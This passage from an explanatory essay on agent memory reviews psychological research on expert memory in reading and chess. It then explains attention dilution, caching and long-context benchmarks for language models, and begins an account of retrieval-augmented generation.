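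Delaney and Ericsson (2016), in *Long-Term Working Memory and Transient Storage in Reading Comprehension*, replied that interruptions disturb readers' access to what they have stored, and that readers have to restore this access when they resume. They also pointed out that the students' accuracy was largely intact. In the first experiment, interrupted students kept 84% of their normal score, while guessing among five answers would have earned only about 3 of 16 points. The students should have done much worse if they had held the earlier paragraphs only in short-term memory.

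The reply is a fair point against Foroughi's broader conclusion, but it also makes the theory harder to test. If the theory allows interruptions to do some harm but doesn't specify how much, it is compatible with almost any result short of total forgetting. Delaney himself wrote in 2018 that the theory's predictions are sometimes too vague and that researchers need to turn it into computational models.

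### Readers who can look back

In the experiments so far, readers could not return to the earlier text. In *Effects of interruption on eye movements and comprehension during reading on digital devices*, Chevet, Baccino and colleagues (2022) sometimes let them. They tracked the eye movements of 35 people reading about how producers make maple syrup, beer, cheese and coffee. Some interruptions began when the reader's gaze reached a particular point in the middle of a paragraph, and others came between paragraphs. During each interruption, the reader had to check four addition problems. Earlier studies had often asked about parts of the text far from any interruption, so Chevet and colleagues wrote questions about the exact information that each interruption affected.

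Comprehension did not suffer, although they had expected it to. People interrupted in the middle of a paragraph went back over what they had just read. Those interrupted between paragraphs could not go back, but they made no more fixations on the next sentence than usual and did no worse on questions that combined facts from the paragraphs before and after the interruption. The results rule out a change in the error rate of more than about 10 percentage points in either direction, which is slightly less than the 11-point drop in Foroughi's first experiment. The findings may differ because of the questions, since combining two facts about cheese takes less synthesis than judging a writer's attitude to science teaching.

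Rereading also makes delays harder to interpret. Zermiani describes a 2012 experiment in which people resumed faster if the last word they had read was highlighted, so part of the delay on a real page is time spent finding one's place. In Zermiani's own eye-tracking work, people resumed sooner if they had both a good memory for spatial layouts and prior knowledge of the subject.

Outside the laboratory, interruptions are frequent and often harmless. In *What breaks the flow of reading?* (2022), 69 people read two Sherlock Holmes stories at home and reported losing attention about every four minutes, through interruptions or wandering thoughts. Those who reported more interruptions unrelated to phones or other media did better on questions about stated facts and on questions that required inference, though the researchers had expected people with more interruptions to do worse on inference.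 Many of these readers chose when to take a break, so the result doesn't show that interruptions help.

### Whether good readers have more working memory

Psychologists often measure working-memory capacity with a reading span test, in which people read a series of sentences and try to remember the last word of each. People with higher spans tend to understand texts better. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that this is because they are more skilled at storing what they read, not because they have more room to hold information while reading. In their view, good and poor readers have the same total capacity, and good readers do better on the span test because it is made of sentences, which they are skilled at storing.

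Delaney's review gives evidence for both sides. People who read more understand texts better, and those who have read a lot lose less of their memory for the gist of sentences as they age, even while their working-memory capacity declines. But later researchers found that span tests that involve very little reading also predict comprehension, which reading skill can't explain.

Chevet and colleagues gave their readers a reading span test and an ordinary digit-span test. People with higher digit spans made fewer errors on the interrupted texts, but reading span did not predict errors. This is weak evidence that a general capacity is involved, because the two measures together explained only 16% of the differences among 35 people.

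Jennifer McVay and Michael Kane offered a different explanation in 2012. They found that people with lower capacity did worse at reading partly because their minds wandered more. Delaney goes further and attributes the whole relationship between capacity and reading to mind-wandering. He argues this could be consistent with long-term working memory. A reader who is paying attention stores the text quickly, whatever their capacity, while a reader whose mind wanders stores very little of it. On this account, capacity matters because it helps people stay focused on the text. If mind-wandering explains only part of the relationship, though, capacity must also help in some other way.

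Differences in retrieval are one possible explanation. Delaney cites evidence that people with higher working memory capacity are also better at using cues to find things in long-term memory. He expects this to matter most for less skilled readers, after very long interruptions, or when many similar memories compete. In his 2016 dissertation, *Do Interruptions Affect Writing and Reading?*, Foroughi reported that interruptions made readers with low capacity worse even at recognizing facts stated in the text. This result is compatible with Ericsson and Kintsch's account, since they accepted that a reader needs enough short-term memory to store new text and hold the cues for retrieving earlier text.

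## Whether retrieval structures explain chess memory

A chess master who looks at a position from an unfamiliar game for five seconds can put most of the pieces back from memory. The master could be attaching the pieces to a structure prepared beforehand, as SF did with digits, or remembering the position by understanding it, as a reader remembers a story. Ericsson and Kintsch thought masters have a prepared structure. In a line Gobet quotes, they said that chess research offers "some of the most compelling evidence" for their theory, but Gobet thinks the theory fails in chess.

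### Real boards and random boards

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research in the 1940s by studying how players choose a move. To his surprise, masters considered better moves than weaker players but did not consider more of them or look further ahead. De Groot suspected that masters saw more in a position from the start, so he showed players positions from real games for a few seconds and had them rebuild each one. Masters and grandmasters typically replaced 23 or 24 of 25 pieces correctly, and weaker players did much worse.

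In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the experiment with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a middle-game position of about 25 pieces, the master placed 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not have a better general memory for where objects are.

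The master recalled 16 pieces, well short of de Groot's results. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable" and that others came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, his score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised four of the nine but did almost as well on the other five, so he wasn't relying on memory of particular games.

### Chunks in short-term memory

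Chase and Simon explained these results by chunks. If a master remembers 20 pieces and has room for about five chunks in short-term memory, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they had the players copy a position that stayed in view. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, so Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the start of a new chunk. They applied the same rule when players rebuilt a position from memory.

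In chunking theory, a player's short-term memory holds only a label for each chunk, and the label leads to a familiar pattern in long-term memory. Chase and Simon first estimated that an expert knows about 50,000 such patterns. The patterns also bring plausible moves to mind, which would explain how masters find good moves without searching further than other players. A random board contains few familiar patterns, so a master has few chunks to label.

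If a player keeps only the labels, anything that clears short-term memory should make the player forget the position. In 1976, Neil Charness gave players another task for 30 seconds between seeing a position and rebuilding it. Their recall fell only slightly, although similar interruptions badly impair memory for nonsense strings of letters. Delaney adds that long, demanding interruptions had small but reliable effects. Other researchers found that players could remember several briefly shown boards in a row. Most of a position must therefore reach long-term memory within seconds, but the original chunking theory held that learning a single new chunk takes about eight seconds.

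Players seem to store positions as they think about them. Ericsson describes a 1979 experiment by Lane and Robertson in which good players chose the best move in a position. They remembered the position equally well whether or not they expected a memory test. When they instead counted the pieces on light and dark squares, they remembered much more if they knew a test was coming.

### A retrieval cue for each square

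Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that skilled players have a retrieval structure with a cue for each of the board's 64 squares. A player associates each piece with the cue for its square and also relates the pieces to one another. To recall what is on a square, the player thinks of that square.

The best evidence comes from PS, a player just below master level whom Ericsson and Oliver tested in the 1980s. PS could play blindfold chess (without seeing the board) at close to his normal strength. In one experiment he read the moves of a game from a screen and kept track of the position in his head. After about 20 moves by each side, the screen showed him the names of all 64 squares in random order, and he had to say what was on each. He was right more than 95% of the time and took about two seconds per square, only a second longer than when he could see the board.

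PS then memorised two positions, studying each for about 11 seconds. He took 2.4 seconds to answer when the questions switched between the boards at random. When they stayed on one board, his time fell to just over a second within a few questions. This would be expected if he had a single set of 64 cues and could use it for only one board at a time. He also seems to have checked squares one by one instead of inspecting a mental picture. From memory, he took 5.4 seconds to count the pieces in a row of eight squares and 3.9 seconds for a block of four. When he could see the board, he counted rows faster than blocks.

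Gobet accepts that this rapid access to single squares is some of the strongest evidence for the theory. But PS was remembering ordinary middle-game positions, where he could also have used familiar patterns. Random boards are a better test, because someone with a cue for every square should be able to use those cues for any arrangement of pieces, just as SF could remember 80 random digits.

Masters recall random boards poorly. After seeing one for up to ten seconds, they place about 5.5 of 25 pieces correctly on average. Even after 60 seconds, they place no more than 70% correctly. When an experimenter dictates the pieces at one every two seconds, slower than SF heard digits, masters recall around 60%.

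Gobet and Simon, in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, measured how recall grows with viewing time. They showed positions to five masters, eight players of the next rank down, known as experts, and seven Class A players, who are strong amateurs. The viewing times ranged from one second to 60. They fitted the results with the curve

$$P = 100 - Be^{-c(t-1)}$$

where $P$ is the percentage of pieces correct after $t$ seconds, $100 - B$ is the percentage correct after one second, and $c$ determines how quickly the player picks up the rest. The table converts $c$ into the share of the missing pieces that a player gains with each further second.

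| Players | Real board, after 1 second | Real board, share of the rest gained per second | Random board, after 1 second | Random board, share of the rest gained per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 25% | 3% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Experts | 34% | 7% | 15% | 1.2% |
| Masters | 71% | 35% | 19% | 1.8% |

The curve fits the masters' scores on real boards only loosely, but the contrast between real and random boards is too large for that to matter. Masters start lower and learn more slowly on random boards than Class A players do on real ones. Masters still have a small advantage over weaker players on random boards, which Chase and Simon missed with only three players.

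Gobet also calculates that storing 25 pieces in five seconds, one after another, would leave a master 200 milliseconds for each. The other experts Ericsson and Kintsch discuss had at least a second per item. A player might store several pieces at once, but the theory would still have a problem. Masters should find random boards easy if they can attach any piece to its square that quickly, and if they can't, they must remember real boards in some other way.

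Chess players who see pieces one at a time remember them better when the pieces appear in natural groups than when they appear column by column or at random. By contrast, JC, the waiter, was no less accurate when customers' orders came in a random sequence.

Blindfold play is weaker evidence for a mental board than it first appears. Pertti Saariluoma dictated games at one half-move every two seconds and asked players where the pieces stood after 30 half-moves. Masters got more than 90% right, even when the moves were random, provided they were legal. When the moves could break the rules, masters scored about 20%, barely better than weak players. If masters had a retrieval cue for each of the 64 squares, they should have been able to update the board just as easily after an illegal move. Saariluoma proposed that random legal moves disturb a position slowly, so familiar patterns survive for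 a while, whereas illegal moves soon destroy them.

Ericsson and Kintsch's theory can accommodate these results if players attach whole patterns, not single pieces, to the higher levels of the structure. But Gobet points out that the patterns would then explain the results without the 64 squares. The theory would also need to explain how PS got from a pattern to the contents of a single square.

### Templates with slots

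Gobet and Simon's alternative grew out of EPAM, a computer program that Simon and Edward Feigenbaum developed to model perception and memory. EPAM recognises an item by running it through a branching series of tests, and it adds tests when necessary to tell two items apart. In 1995, Howard Richman, James Staszewski and Simon published EPAM-IV, a version that simulated how DD, the second digit-span expert, learned his skill over about 850 sessions. For example, the program could learn to recognise a group starting 4, 6, 4 as a ten-mile time of 46 minutes and forty-something seconds.

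EPAM-IV also had a retrieval structure, made of slots. A slot is a blank that accepts one type of content, such as a digit or a known pattern, and the program needed 200 milliseconds to fill one. Ericsson and Kintsch's retrieval structure has cues but no slots. EPAM-IV closely matched how long DD took to learn lists and how accurately he recalled them. The match shows that slots can produce DD's performance, but not that he used them.

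DD built his structure deliberately. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in chess memory*, proposed that chess players acquire something similar without trying to. A pattern that a player sees often enough becomes a template, with a fixed core of pieces and slots for details that vary. Players have many templates, each for a particular kind of position, and can use one only after recognising that kind of position.

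CHREST, the program that implements the theory, learned one template with a core of 13 pieces, seven white (including pawns on c4 and e4) and six black. The template also has slots for squares whose contents vary, such as g1, and for pieces whose location varies, such as White's rook. In one position, the program filled five slots, with the white king on g1, a white rook on e1, a white bishop on f1, a black knight on d7 and a black pawn on b7, so it could store 18 pieces as one chunk.

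The program can hold three chunks in short-term memory. It takes 50 milliseconds to put a chunk there, 250 milliseconds to fill a slot, two seconds to add to an existing chunk, and eight seconds to learn a new one. These times explain why masters remember real boards so quickly. A master recognises a template and fills each slot in a fraction of a second. Random boards almost never resemble a template, so a master can only recognise the few small patterns that occur by chance and then learn more of the board slowly.

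The theory also explains results that chunking theory could not easily explain. A player may remember a position through an interruption by keeping a single label for a large template in mind or, given about eight seconds, by learning a new route to the template in long-term memory. Players can remember several boards because each needs only one template, but they have trouble with four or five. One master practised a mnemonic technique for telling the boards apart for 150 sessions and still levelled off at about eight boards.

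Gobet and Simon trained three versions of CHREST on positions from masters' games. The versions learned 500, 10,000 and 300,000 patterns. Gobet and Simon chose these numbers so that each version would roughly match one group of players after five seconds of viewing. The versions also mostly matched the players at other viewing times, which was the real test because the numbers had not been chosen to fit those results. After ten seconds with real positions, the largest version placed 84% of the pieces correctly, but only 64.5% with its slots turned off. Human masters averaged 92%, so the slots help considerably, but the model still remembers less than masters do. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters may know more than 300,000 patterns.

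Other knowledge may account for part of the gap. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes an argument by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang that familiar patterns alone cannot explain experts' memory. Their example is a "bad bishop", a bishop on the same colour of square as several pawns. Boards that look different can each contain one, so a player has to understand the idea to notice it.

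*The mind's eye in blindfold chess* argues that template theory accounts for most of the data on blindfold play but doesn't specify how players screen out irrelevant information. In its experiments, masters followed games on boards that also displayed irrelevant positions, which disturbed the masters only if those positions changed during the game.

### The exchange of 2000

Gobet's objections went beyond chess. He complained that Ericsson and Kintsch never define "patterns" and "schemas", on which much of their theory depends. They also don't say how long a player needs to store a cue, whether cues fade, or what can be stored at each level of the structure. Without these details, he argued, nobody can work out what the theory predicts.

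He also argued that they use "retrieval structure" for three different things:

- A general-purpose structure that a person builds on purpose and can use for any material of the right type. SF's outline and the method of loci are examples.
- The structure that a reader builds within seconds while understanding a text, and which soon becomes harder to use.
- Knowledge of a subject, which the reader already has and which helps to organise the text.

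Gobet thought that Ericsson and Kintsch had wrongly extended the general-purpose kind from digits and dinner orders to chess.

Ericsson and Kintsch (2000), in *Shortcomings of generic retrieval structures with slots*, replied that the two theories were difficult to compare because theirs was a general framework for how experts expand their working memory in many fields, whereas template theory simulated only memory for chess positions. They agreed that researchers use "retrieval structure" for different mechanisms, but thought that Gobet's comparison relied on questionable interpretations of their theory.

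In *Retrieval structures and schemata*, Gobet (2000) answers several more of Ericsson and Kintsch's points. Ericsson and Kintsch said that their 1995 paper had excluded studies of experts' memory unless superior memory defined the expertise, and that their interest in chess was in how players choose a move. Gobet welcomed the clarification but said that readers could easily have taken the 1995 paper to cover chess recall. He added that template theory also applies to choosing moves, through a model called SEARCH, which predicts how players search through possible moves but can't play chess. Ericsson and Kintsch also claimed that slots hold only single elements such as digits. Gobet said this was incorrect because slots can hold whole chunks.

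The reply protects Ericsson and Kintsch's theory from the results on random boards, but chess recall can't be evidence for a theory that doesn't cover it. Template theory explains recall clearly better, because it makes numerical predictions that experiments can disprove, and most of them are about right. Neither side had a full account of how a player uses the remembered position to choose a move. Delaney thinks both approaches may be needed, or that a new theory could replace them.

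### Remembering positions without being able to play

Ericsson and Harris wanted to know whether someone could match a master's recall without learning to play well. Their subject was BB, an undergraduate who knew only the names of the pieces and how they move. About three times a week she spent an hour looking at positions for five seconds each and rebuilding them.

After 43 sessions, BB's score had risen from 18% to 67%, slightly above the 62% that Chase and Simon's master scored on his first set of positions. She was behind his 81% on calmer positions and far behind de Groot's masters. Counting backwards by threes before she rebuilt a position had no significant effect, so she was using long-term memory, as experienced players do. Her score on random boards stayed between 12% and 17%. BB's only aim was to remember where the pieces were. A cue for each square would have been ideal for that,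 but she doesn't seem to have developed such cues.

She learned to look for common arrangements, such as pawns in a diagonal line or pieces that had not yet moved. She called some of them "candlesticks", including one that players call a fianchettoed bishop. Her favourite patterns were also the most common in masters' games, but she ignored which pieces attacked or defended one another. Delaney says that what she had learned was useful only for placing pieces in a memory test, not for playing chess. Becoming a master takes about ten years. Gobet argues that she had learned a small part of what masters know and made up for the rest with associations from everyday life.

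Research on doctors is another reason not to equate memory with expertise. In several studies, people with intermediate medical training recalled more about a case than experienced doctors did. Experienced doctors may reach a diagnosis sooner and so spend less time on the details, or they may remember the case in more abstract terms. They are also older, which could explain some of the difference.

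For someone designing an agent's memory, the important distinction is between a general index for recall and domain knowledge that organises facts for use. SF's outline was a general index that was ready before the digits arrived and worked for any digits, but it held no information about what the digits could be used for. A chess master can use a template only in the right kind of position, but the template is linked to possible moves and plans.

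An agent that fixes software might file its notes by date, which is a general index. It can store any fact this way and find it again if it knows the date, but the date doesn't indicate which notes matter for the current fault. The agent might instead have a form for a familiar type of fault, with blanks for the affected component, the latest change and the fixes already tried. The form gathers what the agent needs for its next step, provided that it has recognised the type of fault correctly. The comparison has limits, since a computer can store a random chessboard perfectly without templates. But an agent with a perfect record of the board would still be much like BB if it didn't know which facts matter for the next move.

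Organising facts for use can also mislead an expert. Delaney cites a 2008 study in which Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet found that the templates masters activated when they first analysed a position could restrict their thinking. SF's outline carried no expectations about the digits, so it could not have misled him in this way. An agent that puts a new fault under a familiar heading could keep trying the usual fixes, and its form may have no field for the detail that would reveal the mistake.

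## Long context windows

The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to keep the whole record of its task in the context window. Nothing is lost, and nobody has to decide in advance what to save. But at each step the model still has to find the relevant part of the record, and how well it does so depends on the attention mechanism.

### How attention finds a token

Suppose an agent has been repairing a program for several hours. A line near the start of its record reads "The test database listens on port 5433." The agent is now writing a command to connect to that database and has just written the word "port". To continue correctly, the model needs the number from the earlier line.

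For every token, the model calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what information would be useful at that point in the text. The key encodes what kind of information the token offers later tokens, and the value is that information.

The model compares the query of the newest token, "port", with the key of each token so far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a score $s_i$ for token $i$. (Models usually also divide by the square root of the list's length, so that longer lists don't produce larger scores.) The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

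$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

For example, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value $v_i$ by its weight and adds up the results, $\sum_i w_i v_i$. If 5433 has most of the weight, the sum is mostly information about that number, and the model can write it.

All this happens in a single attention head. A large model has dozens of layers, each with many heads, and every head has its own queries and keys.

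### Dilution

Softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score, so a long record can drown out the right token. In an idealised case, one relevant token scores 8 points higher than all the others, which score the same as each other. Since $e^8$ is about 2,981, the relevant token counts for as much as 2,981 of the others. In a window of $n$ tokens, its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^8}{e^8 + (n - 1)}$$

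| Tokens in the window | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

At 100,000 tokens, 97% of what this head passes on comes from irrelevant text.

Real models can avoid this in several ways. The required score advantage grows much more slowly than the text. To keep 75% of the weight among 100,000 tokens, the relevant token needs an advantage of 12.6 instead of 8, and training on long texts can teach a model to produce larger gaps. Most real distractors also score far below the closest few, so the number of serious competitors can stay small as the text grows.

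Some attention heads, called retrieval heads, also specialise in finding a passage and copying from it. *HeadMem* (2026) uses them to build a compact memory for later questions. In some models, many layers attend only to nearby tokens, while the other layers search the full record. A model that reasons before it answers can copy the line about port 5433 into its reasoning, which puts the number among the most recent tokens.

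These methods help less when the distractors resemble the target. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by keeping the right passage in the window and adding others around it. Passages that a search had retrieved for the question lowered accuracy more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as more were added. An agent's record contains many such near matches, since the agent may have tried to connect to several databases on several ports.

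### What a long window costs

When a model processes a text, it compares each token with all the tokens before it. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 500,000 comparisons per attention head. For a million tokens, it is about 500 billion, so a text that is a thousand times longer takes a million times as many comparisons.

The software stores each token's key and value in a cache so that the agent doesn't have to repeat this work at every step. The software can reuse them because they depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they don't change when the record grows. At the next step, the model processes only the new tokens, although it still compares each of them with everything in the cache.

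Fable 5.2 currently costs $8 per million input tokens without a cache, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. It costs $10 per million to write tokens to a cache that lasts five minutes, and $0.20 per million to read them from a cache. For an agent that takes 100 short steps with 500,000 tokens in its window, the input would cost $400 without caching. Writing those tokens to the cache once and reading them 99 times would reduce that to about $15, provided that the cache does not expire between steps.

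Caching also means that deleting a mistake near the start of the agent's record takes extra computation, because the model has to recalculate the keys and values of everything after it. Leaving the mistake in often takes less computation.

### Position effects and planted sentences

"Lost in the Middle" (2023) became the best-known evidence that models use long texts unevenly. Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models tended to do best when it was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle.

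One source of such effects is that attention scores depend partly on position. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. The score for a pair of tokens therefore changes with the distance between them, even if their content is the same. Researchers are still working on the problem in small models, but the 2023 results are too old to indicate how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

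Another test from 2023, Greg Kamradt's needle in a haystack, is simpler. The tester plants a sentence at some depth in a long document and asks the model about it. This tests only whether the model can find a single item, not whether it understood the rest of the document. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the planted sentence is also unusually easy to find because it is unrelated to the text around it. The paper instead tested models on novels, using pairs of closely matched statements written by people who had read the novels.

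### Questions that share no words with the answer

In ordinary planted-sentence tests, the question often repeats words from the planted sentence, so the model can easily find it by matching words. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed this help in their 2025 test NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching". In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is "Which character has been to Dresden?" To connect the two, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

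*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports how two small open models did on NoLiMa and on a more ordinary question-answering test.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
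| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

When the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by about a tenth on ordinary questions and by more than half on NoLiMa. When the researchers used the question to adjust how position affects attention, its NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens rose from 36.7% to 56.5%. So in many of its failures, the model could have answered from the text in its window but gave the right sentence too little weight. Even with this adjustment, its score fell to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens. Both models are far weaker than the leading ones, so their scores are evidence about which questions are hard, not about what the best agents can do.

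A wrong answer could mean that the model missed the planted sentence or that it found the sentence but reasoned badly. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore adapted NoLiMa so that models must also cite the planted sentence as evidence, in texts of up to a million characters. It concluded that the main difficulty is finding the sentence. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer contexts reduce performance even when retrieval is perfect. Both could be right, though they seem to conflict. A NoLiMa question takes only a step or two of reasoning once the model has the sentence, so most of the difficulty is bound to be in finding it. When a task takes more reasoning, irrelevant text has more opportunity to cause errors after retrieval.

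### Telling eight similar items apart

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) test uses distractors that are very similar to the target. In the hardest version, a long conversation contains the same request eight times, such as for a poem about a particular topic, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them, such as the fourth. The model can't identify the right poem by topic alone because all eight share the same topic. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct text.

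Most of the scores below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. The scores for Opus 4.7 come from the website All Things How.

| Model | 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | About 500,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 32.6% |
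| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 32.2% |

Window size predicts these scores poorly. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both accept a million tokens, and Opus 4.7 is better at programming, but it scores less than half as high as Opus 4.6 on the longest texts. Gemini 3 Flash scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro, even though it is the lighter model. It seems that telling similar items apart in a long text depends on training, and that a model can lose this skill while its developer improves something else.

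In the newest result, which the programmer Simon Willison reports on his blog, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. OpenAI released the model in September 2026. For this kind of search, dilution is therefore largely no longer a problem in at least one model.

### Following links through a long text

In the tests described so far, the model can stop once it has found the right passage. Graphwalks, another OpenAI test, requires it to combine many passages. The context window is filled with statements that one node in a network points to another, and the nodes have meaningless names made of digits and letters. In the easier task, the model must list a node's parents, which are all the nodes that point to it. In the harder one, it must list the nodes that are exactly a certain number of steps from a starting point. The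 model can't look for the second step until it has found the first, so missing an early link can make it miss all the nodes beyond that link.

The next table gives scores out of 100 on the harder question. Missing and wrong nodes both lower the score. The first two rows are from the Opus 4.6 system card. The others are from the website Agentpedia, which took them from Anthropic's June 2026 card.

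| Model | Problems of 256,000 tokens | Full one-million-token set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.9 | 25.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The right-hand column understates the effect of length. According to Anthropic, half of the problems in the one-million-token set are 256,000 tokens long. Opus 4.6 averaged 41.2 overall, so it must have scored about 21 on the long half. If the June scores cover the same mix, Mythos 5 scored about 68 on that half. That is a large improvement within months, but Mythos 5 still did much worse on the longest problems than on the shorter ones. On the easier question about parents, it scored 97.5 on the full set, so finding links was not its main difficulty.

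Scores from different developers on this test are hard to compare because Anthropic changed how it is scored and worded. The original scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered that no nodes qualified, and the original wording didn't make clear whether to include nodes at intermediate steps. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* that the new scores can't be compared with the older, much lower ones from outside Anthropic, because nobody outside the company knows how often the right answer was "none".

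By July 2026, Anthropic had dropped both MRCR and Graphwalks from the long-context part of its system cards. Its card for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 report only ProgramBench there. In this test, an agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks and Opus 5 passed 85.4%, in runs that used up to the full million tokens.

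Anthropic prefers ProgramBench because it is closer to practical work. But it is a weaker test of memory, because an agent that forgets how the original program behaves can run it again. An agent could also fail because it programs poorly. The change makes it harder to tell from system cards whether long-context reading is still improving.

### Selection at reading time

SF, the digit-span expert, knew how he would have to recall the digits, so he attached a cue to each group as he heard it. A context window keeps every token but attaches no cue chosen for later use. Attention keys are the closest equivalent, because the model matches later queries against them. But it computes the keys automatically, usually without information about what the agent will need from that part of the record. Training makes the keys useful on average but does not tailor them to the current task.

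Selection therefore happens entirely at reading time and depends on the query. If the record mentions six ports and the agent's latest step does not indicate which database it means, the query matches all six. The later search would be much easier if the agent had written "port for the test database, needed for the final check" when it first saw the number. Instructions at the start of the window can partly make up for the lack of such a note, because the keys of later tokens can then reflect the task.

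### Whether long windows make separate memory unnecessary

Some people expect better training and longer windows to solve the memory problem without a separate store. They have a good argument, since the best MRCR score on texts of up to a million tokens rose from 78% in February 2026 to 96% in September. Caching has also made it cheap to reread a long record. If Graphwalks scores keep rising too, an agent could keep its whole record in the window and use attention to select what it needs.

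The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that no breakthrough in "continual learning", meaning training that continues during use, is necessary. He found that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex picked up his preferences and his computer's recurring problems by reading his earlier projects, and he compares this to what an engineer learns over weeks on the job. This is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from what it reads without any change to its weights. It is weaker evidence against separate memory, because Ball's computer acted as an external store. The projects were files on it, and the models had to find them and read them into their windows.

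Some tasks are also too long for any current window. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that an agent answers by searching the web, accuracy on the hardest ones rose meaningfully as the total token limit increased from one million to ten million. The agent could use that many tokens only because the software periodically replaced the agent's record with a summary. Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, still has a window of one million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

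The companies with the best long-context scores are still building other kinds of memory. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a new way for Codex, its programming agent, to preserve and retrieve information when the window fills up. Both companies would have little reason to do this if a window were enough for their customers' longest tasks.

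Reading the full text is not always best, even when it fits in the context window. On LOFT, a collection of long-text tasks, *UNREAL* found that a model did better reading only selected passages than the full text, however many it selected. Better training may remove this difference, as it has nearly removed errors on MRCR.

Training is less likely to remove the need to maintain a record. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu et al., 2026) distinguishes capacity, which a long window provides, from memory, which also involves deciding what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete. If someone moves the test database to port 5440 halfway through a task, the window then contains both the old and new port numbers, and the old one may appear in fifty commands that once worked. A capable model can usually infer that the later number is right, but it must infer this again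 each time it needs the port. With a maintained store, the agent could correct the entry once.

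## External stores and how agents search them

An external store can hold far more text than any context window, and text that stays in it uses none of the agent's tokens. But a separate search has to pick out a few passages to copy into the window, usually before the model has seen any of them.

### Retrieval-augmented generation step by step

Most systems search their stores by retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Before anyone asks a question, the software first splits each document into passages. In the standard set-up that *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) uses for comparison, each passage is 300 tokens long and overlaps the next by 20%, so a sentence cut off at the end of one passage is usually complete in the next. A 30,000-token manual becomes about 125 passages.

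A small model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,024 in this set-up) that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so "I can't log in" should end up close to "recovering access to an account", even though the two share no words.

When a question arrives, the software embeds it as well and measures how similar it is to each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question with embedding $q$ and a passage with embedding $p$, it is

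$$\cos(q,p) = \frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}}$$

The top line is the same multiplication and addition that produces an attention score. The bottom line removes the effect of the numbers' overall size. A passage scores 1 if its numbers are in the same proportions as the question's, and 0 if the two have nothing in common.

The software fetches the $k$ passages with the highest scores and places them in the context window with the question. The model then writes its answer. The number $k$ is small. For example, the search tool in *A-RAG* (2026), an agent that runs its own searches, fetches five passages by default.

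This search is much coarser than attention, which uses separate keys for every token. RAG software computes only one embedding for each passage, and does so before it receives the question.

### A note that does not resemble the question

Suppose an assistant has stored four things that a user told it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each embedding has only three numbers, which measure how much the text is about animals, flowers and meals. Real embeddings are longer, and their individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings. The user asks, "Would lilies make a good centrepiece for my dinner party?", which has the embedding (0, 4, 3).

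| Stored note | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
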